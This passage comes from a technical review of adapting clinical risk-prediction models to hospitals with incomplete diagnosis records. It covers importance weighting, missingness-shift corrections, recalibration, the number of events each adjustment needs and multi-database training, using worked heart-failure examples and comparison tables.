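1. Combine the two sets of patients and fit a model that estimates, from the predictors, which population each patient comes from.
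2. Give each development patient a weight equal to the estimated odds of coming from the target population.
3. Re-estimate the prediction model on the development patients, using these weights.

In the heart failure example, 240 of 1,000 development patients have a diabetes code. If 60 of 1,000 target patients have one, each development patient with a code gets a weight of 60/240 = 0.25, and each one without a code gets 940/760 = 1.24.

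The same weights can be used to estimate the model's AUC in the target population:

Weighted AUC = Σ wᵢwⱼsᵢⱼ ÷ Σ wᵢwⱼ

The sums cover every pair of a case i and a non-case j in the development data. Here w is a patient's weight, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if the case has the higher score, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model* (Li, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2023) develops methods for this task. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) warns that poor weights can produce a poor estimate. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) therefore includes a "doubly robust" estimator, which combines the weights with a model of the outcome and needs only one of the two to be right.

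Re-estimating the model with weights helps only if the model is too simple. If risk rises steeply after 70 but the model assumes a straight line, weighting makes the line fit best at the ages most common in the target population. Steingrimsson and colleagues explain that a model with the correct form needs no weights. The one-predictor diabetes model, for example, still predicts 25% and 5.3% after weighting.

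The method has two main assumptions. Every combination of predictors in the target population must be possible in the development population, and patients with the same recorded predictors must have the same risk in both. Missing diagnoses violate the second assumption. At 25% capture, patients without a diabetes code have a risk of 9.0%, compared with 5.3% in the development data, so the weighted AUC is 0.592, above the true value of 0.550.

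In *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, Steingrimsson, Robertson and colleagues point out that the same-risk assumption cannot be tested without outcome data from the target population, and they recommend checking how much the results change if it is wrong. In the example, if target patients without a code have 1, 1.5 or 2 times the risk of similar development patients, the estimated AUC is 0.592, 0.559 or 0.540, and the expected number of events is 64, 89 or 114. If the hospital suspects that many diagnoses are missing, these ranges are more useful than a single estimate.

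### When the gaps are visible

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, study two populations that differ only in what gets recorded. They show that the same-risk assumption can hold if the data mark which values are missing. The model then treats "not measured" as different from "normal". Patients with the same recorded values and the same missing values have the same risk in both populations, so importance weighting works as usual.

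This result holds only if the gaps are random or depend only on predictors that are never missing. It does not apply to the lactate example in the previous section, where the decision to test depended on signs of illness not recorded in the data. Catoire and colleagues warn that a change in testing habits can cancel the benefit of using missing indicators.

Stokes, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adaptation under MNAR Missingness*, extended the method to cases where whether a value is missing depends on unrecorded information. They first filled in the missing values separately in each population, using methods designed for this kind of missingness, and then applied importance weights. They tested this approach on intensive care records from two American regions. Values for 57 predictors were missing, on average, about 18% of the time in the South and 13% in the Northeast.

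None of the imputation methods tested did much better than filling in the mean. One problem was that few patients in one region had close counterparts in the other, so weighting could not make the two groups alike. Models trained on outcomes from the target region had much lower error, which suggests that the link between predictors and outcomes also differed between regions.

*Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) applies importance weights to the imputation itself, because patients with a measurement may differ from those without one. All of these methods need to know which values are missing, so they cannot handle cases where an unrecorded diagnosis is coded as zero.

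### When missing codes look like zeros

Zhou and colleagues describe such hidden gaps in the records of a regional healthcare provider. Of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19, 40.5% had a recorded vaccination, but according to public data, 75.7% to 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. If the tested adults were typical of the region, the records captured about half of those who were vaccinated.

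They also prove that an unadjusted model can do worse than predicting the average outcome for everyone. Suppose an outcome y depends on two predictors:

- x₁ is random, with a variance of 1.
- x₂ = −3x₁ + random variation with a variance of 1.
- y = 3x₁ + x₂ + random variation with a variance of 1.

The effects of x₁ on y cancel out, so y has a variance of only 2. A model trained on complete data correctly learns weights of 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. If the target population never records x₁, the model uses x₂ alone, still with a weight of 1, and x₁ no longer offsets the large variation in x₂. The model's mean squared error is then 10, five times the error from always predicting the average. The best weight for x₂ alone is 0.1.

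A model can also perform poorly when two predictors carry the same information and hospitals differ in which one they record. If the development hospital records metformin but seldom diabetes, its model will rely on the drug. At a hospital that records diabetes but seldom metformin, the model will miss most people with diabetes, even though their diagnoses are recorded.

### Correcting a model with code frequencies

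Zhou and colleagues' correction starts from the observation that a hospital can often estimate how complete its records are relative to the development data, even if it does not know the capture rate in either. Let q be the true proportion of patients with a disease, the same in both populations. The share with a code is then q multiplied by the capture rate, and q cancels out of the ratio:

k = code frequency in target ÷ code frequency in development = capture rate in target ÷ capture rate in development

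The weights in a linear regression depend only on averages of products of the variables. If codes are missing at random, each average in the target population is a multiple of the same average in the development data:

| Average | Multiply the development value by |
|---|---|
| Code j × outcome | kⱼ |
| Code i × code j | kᵢkⱼ |
| Code j × itself | kⱼ |

The new weights come from the usual regression formula:

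New weights = (matrix of target averages for pairs of predictors)⁻¹ × (target averages of each predictor × outcome)

The main formula in the paper multiplies the predictor–outcome averages by 1 − k, but its appendix derives k, which is correct.

Suppose the development data capture 80% of diabetes diagnoses, so 192 of 1,000 patients have a diabetes code, 48 of whom are cases. In the target population, 60 of 1,000 have a code, so k = 60/192 = 0.3125. The correction places 48 × 0.3125 = 15 cases among the 60 patients with a code and the other 85 among the 940 without one. The predicted risks are 25% and 9.0%, which match the true risks. The analyst needed neither outcomes from the target population nor the capture rate in either population.

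For other types of model, the analyst can randomly delete a proportion 1 − k of each code from the development data and retrain the model. This works fully only if the target records are less complete than the development data for every predictor. For the earlier model using age and diabetes, it would restore calibration at 25% capture and raise the AUC from 0.693 to 0.698, the same as refitting on target outcomes.

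The assumption most likely to fail is that the disease is equally common in both populations. The table shows the results of applying a model developed on complete records to two populations with the same number of diabetes codes.

| | Less diabetes, complete records | Same patients as at development, 25% capture |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a code | 60 | 60 |
| Events that occur | 64.5 | 100 |
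| Events predicted after importance weighting | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| Events predicted after the missingness-shift correction | 100 | 100 |

Each method is right in one population and badly wrong in the other, and the hospital cannot tell from the recorded predictors which population it has. It needs outside evidence, such as a health survey or linked claims for a sample of patients.

The correction also assumes that whether a code is missing has nothing to do with the patient's health. If doctors record severe diabetes more often than mild diabetes, patients with a diabetes code will have a higher risk than the correction predicts. Related codes that go missing together are less of a problem for the linear version, because the analyst can count how often two codes appear together in the target records instead of calculating it from k. Rare codes are harder to handle because if only ten patients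 have a code, chance alone could easily change k by half.

### How well the correction works

Zhou and colleagues tested the correction on two simulated datasets and three public ones. In the public datasets, they created new outcomes and deleted values at random. The table shows the mean squared error of linear models divided by the outcome's variance, so a model that always predicts the average outcome scores about 1.

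| Data | Trained on target outcomes | Unadjusted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two predictors with the same information | 0.178 | 1.259 | 0.186 |
| Two predictors with opposing effects | 0.206 | 1.103 | 0.209 |
| Census incomes | 0.362 | 0.380 | 0.363 |
| Bank customers | 0.433 | 0.480 | 0.442 |
| Thyroid patients | 0.251 | 0.320 | 0.291 |

The correction removed most of the avoidable error in four of the five datasets and nearly half of it in the thyroid data. It was not always necessary with a more flexible model. In the first dataset, unadjusted gradient boosting performed as well as a version trained on target outcomes, probably because it had learned that either predictor alone was enough to predict the outcome.

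These tests met the method's assumptions by design. The team also tried it on real intensive care records from two hospitals, with 3,006 and 2,663 patients, to predict death within 48 hours. The AUCs were:

| Model moved | Trained at the target hospital | Unadjusted | Linear correction | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 to hospital 1 | 0.713 | 0.593 | 0.540 | 0.555 |
| Hospital 1 to hospital 2 | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.556 | 0.511 |

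Both corrections made the ranking worse, and the linear one also tripled the mean squared error. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the hospitals' data probably violated the method's assumptions. For example, about 14% of patients at the first hospital were African American, compared with 7% at the second. The method would treat this difference in a predictor as if the second hospital had failed to record the ethnicity of half its African American patients.

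The result is therefore a poor test of how well the method works for diagnosis codes, but it shows the danger of applying the correction to every predictor automatically. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the method would suit a sudden change in record-keeping at one hospital, where the patients stay much the same. No published study appears to have tested it on patients with high and low record continuity.

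### Recalibration

*Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) compares three assumptions for adjusting a yes/no predictor when a hospital knows only how common the outcome is among its patients. The first keeps the risks with and without the predictor constant, the second keeps the predictor's sensitivity and specificity constant, and the third multiplies several underlying odds by the same factor. In the heart failure example, 10% of patients have the outcome in both populations, so all three leave the predictions at 25% and 5.3%.

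But those risks would produce only 64.5 events in a population with 60 diabetes codes, when 100 occur. Recalibration corrects this mismatch by adjusting the model's predictions on the log-odds scale:

New log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The intercept, a, raises or lowers all the predictions, and the slope, b, spreads them out or draws them together. If the hospital knows only the total number of events, it can keep b at 1 and choose a to match that total. To estimate both, it needs to know which patients had the outcome.

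The next table applies each option to the model with age and diabetes at 25% capture, assuming complete outcomes.

| | True risk | Original model | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75, diabetes code | 44% | 44% | 57% | 50% | 44% |
| 75 or under, diabetes code | 15% | 15% | 23% | 21% | 15% |
| Over 75, no code | 19% | 12% | 18% | 17% | 19% |
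| 75 or under, no code | 5.0% | 2.9% | 4.7% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| AUC | – | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.698 |

Recalibration corrects the total predicted risk, but it worsens predictions that were already correct for patients with a recorded code. It also cannot change the AUC, because any positive slope keeps patients in the same order. Refitting the model corrects both the predicted risks and the order of patients.

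A hospital with both well-recorded and poorly recorded patients can recalibrate the model separately in each group. For the one-predictor model in the mixed population, this raises the pooled AUC from 0.572 to 0.590, the same gain as adding continuity as a predictor.

### How many events each adjustment needs

Re-estimating the intercept takes the fewest events because it is a single number. If 10% of patients have the outcome, the 95% margin of error for the ratio of observed to expected events is roughly 37% with 25 events, 19% with 100 and 9% with 400. A hospital whose model is wrong by a factor of two can therefore improve it with little data.

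Estimating the calibration slope requires more events. When He and colleagues tested their sepsis model in Chengdu, 85 patients died, and the estimated slope was 1.27 with a confidence interval of 0.90 to 1.64. The ideal value of 1 is well inside that interval, so rescaling the predictions could have made them worse. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so reducing it to 0.2 would take about 300 deaths, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1,200.

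Recalibrating each group separately requires enough events in every group. In the mixed population, only 20 of the 100 cases are well recorded, so the margin of error for that group's average risk is about 42%.

Refitting needs the most data because it estimates every weight again. Under an old and rather crude rule of thumb, it needs ten events per weight, or 400 events for a model with 40 predictors. Zhou and colleagues' intensive care results illustrate the risk of having too few events. They trained the local models on about 230 deaths at one hospital and 210 at the other. Both models could rank patients to some extent, but their squared errors were higher than if they had predicted the average death rate for everyone.

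Fine-tuning starts from the original weights and changes them only as far as the local data justify. Zhang's work with Taiwanese claims, described earlier, used as few as 16 local patients with the outcome, but that model had already been trained on data from millions of people. *AutoAdapt* (2026) proposes a related approach that uses a small group of local patients to adapt and combine models from a pretrained library. It keeps a separate group of patients for evaluation, which is essential when the local sample is small.

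Retraining recovers only the performance lost because the model's weights don't suit the new population, which is why it recovered less than half of the AUC that the Danish cancer model lost among American veterans.

### When target outcomes are incomplete

Recalibrating a model to local outcomes can make its predictions less accurate if many of those outcomes are missing. In the mixed population, recalibrating to the outcomes recorded in the EHR would reduce the number of predicted events from 70 to 32, although 100 occur.

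If the hospital can estimate what share of outcomes its EHR captures, perhaps by linking a sample of patients to claims, it can divide the recorded events by that share. It should do this separately for each continuity group:

| | Well recorded | Poorly recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that occur | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Events in the EHR | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Estimate using the overall capture rate (32%) | 37.5 | 62.5 | 100 |
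| Estimate using each group's rate (60% and 25%) | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The overall rate gives the right total but makes well-recorded patients appear to be at higher risk than the others, although both groups have the same risk. Recalibrating each group to the uncorrected EHR outcomes causes a similar error and lowers the pooled AUC from 0.572 to 0.554.

A hospital with poor outcome data may therefore do better with Zhou and colleagues' correction, which takes its outcomes from the development data. With this correction, the model in this example would predict the correct total of 100 events, but only because diabetes is equally common in both populations.

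### Training on several databases

A developer who does not know where a model will be used can prepare it for different recording habits, for example by training it on several databases. Ploddi and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Jenna Reps and colleagues in OHDSI, an international network that converts health records to a common format. The team trained a LASSO model on each of five databases, combined four of the models in various ways, and tested each combination on the fifth database. They repeated this with each database as the test.

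In the new database, the combined models, called ensembles, ranked patients better but were poorly calibrated. Differences in capture rates could produce this pattern. Suppose a developer averages three heart failure models, built at capture rates of 100%, 80% and 25%. For patients without a diabetes code, the models predict risks of 5.3%, 6.4% and 9.0%, which average 6.9%. The ensemble would predict 80 events in a population with 25% capture and about 112 in one with complete records, although 100 occur in each. It would avoid the worst errors but still need local recalibration.

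An ensemble lets each database owner share a model without sharing patient records. A developer who can pool the records could instead choose predictors that work consistently across databases. Ploddi and colleagues describe a method by de Jong and colleagues that adds predictors one at a time and penalises models whose performance varies between groups of patients. This method could exclude a diagnosis that some hospitals record much less often than others, even if it is very useful where the records are good.

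Developers with only one database can simulate different levels of completeness. *MIRRAMS* (2025) hides additional values during training so that a neural network can handle patterns of missing data it has not seen. As in the thinning experiments described earlier, the artificial gaps need to resemble real ones.

A hospital may also be able to choose among several existing models. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) uses summary statistics from a hospital to guide this choice, and notes that the model with the best average performance elsewhere may not be the best for a particular hospital. However, if these statistics count only recorded diagnoses, a hospital with incomplete records will again look like one with healthier patients.

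### Which remedy repairs which fault

The table includes remedies from earlier sections for comparison.

| Remedy | Data needed from the target population | What it can repair | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on high-continuity patients | None | Missing diagnoses and outcomes in the development data | Missing diagnoses in the target records |
| Training on several databases | None | Dependence on one database's recording habits | Local miscalibration |
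| Importance weighting | Recorded predictors | Poor fit of a simple model to a different case mix | Errors caused by hidden missing codes |
| Missingness-shift correction | Code frequencies | Unsuitable weights and wrong average risk, if codes are missing at random and true prevalence is equal | Lost information; differences in the patients themselves |
| New intercept | Total number of events | Wrong average risk | Wrong spread of risks; ranking |
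| New intercept and slope | Predictors and outcomes | Wrong average and spread of risks | Ranking; errors specific to one predictor |
| Separate recalibration by continuity | Predictors, continuity and complete outcomes in each group | Miscalibration within groups; ranking between groups | Ranking within groups |
| Refitting or fine-tuning | Predictors and many complete outcomes | Unsuitable weights, including wrong ranking | Lost information |
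| Linking outside records when the model runs | Records from insurers or other providers | Lost information | Care that no source recorded |
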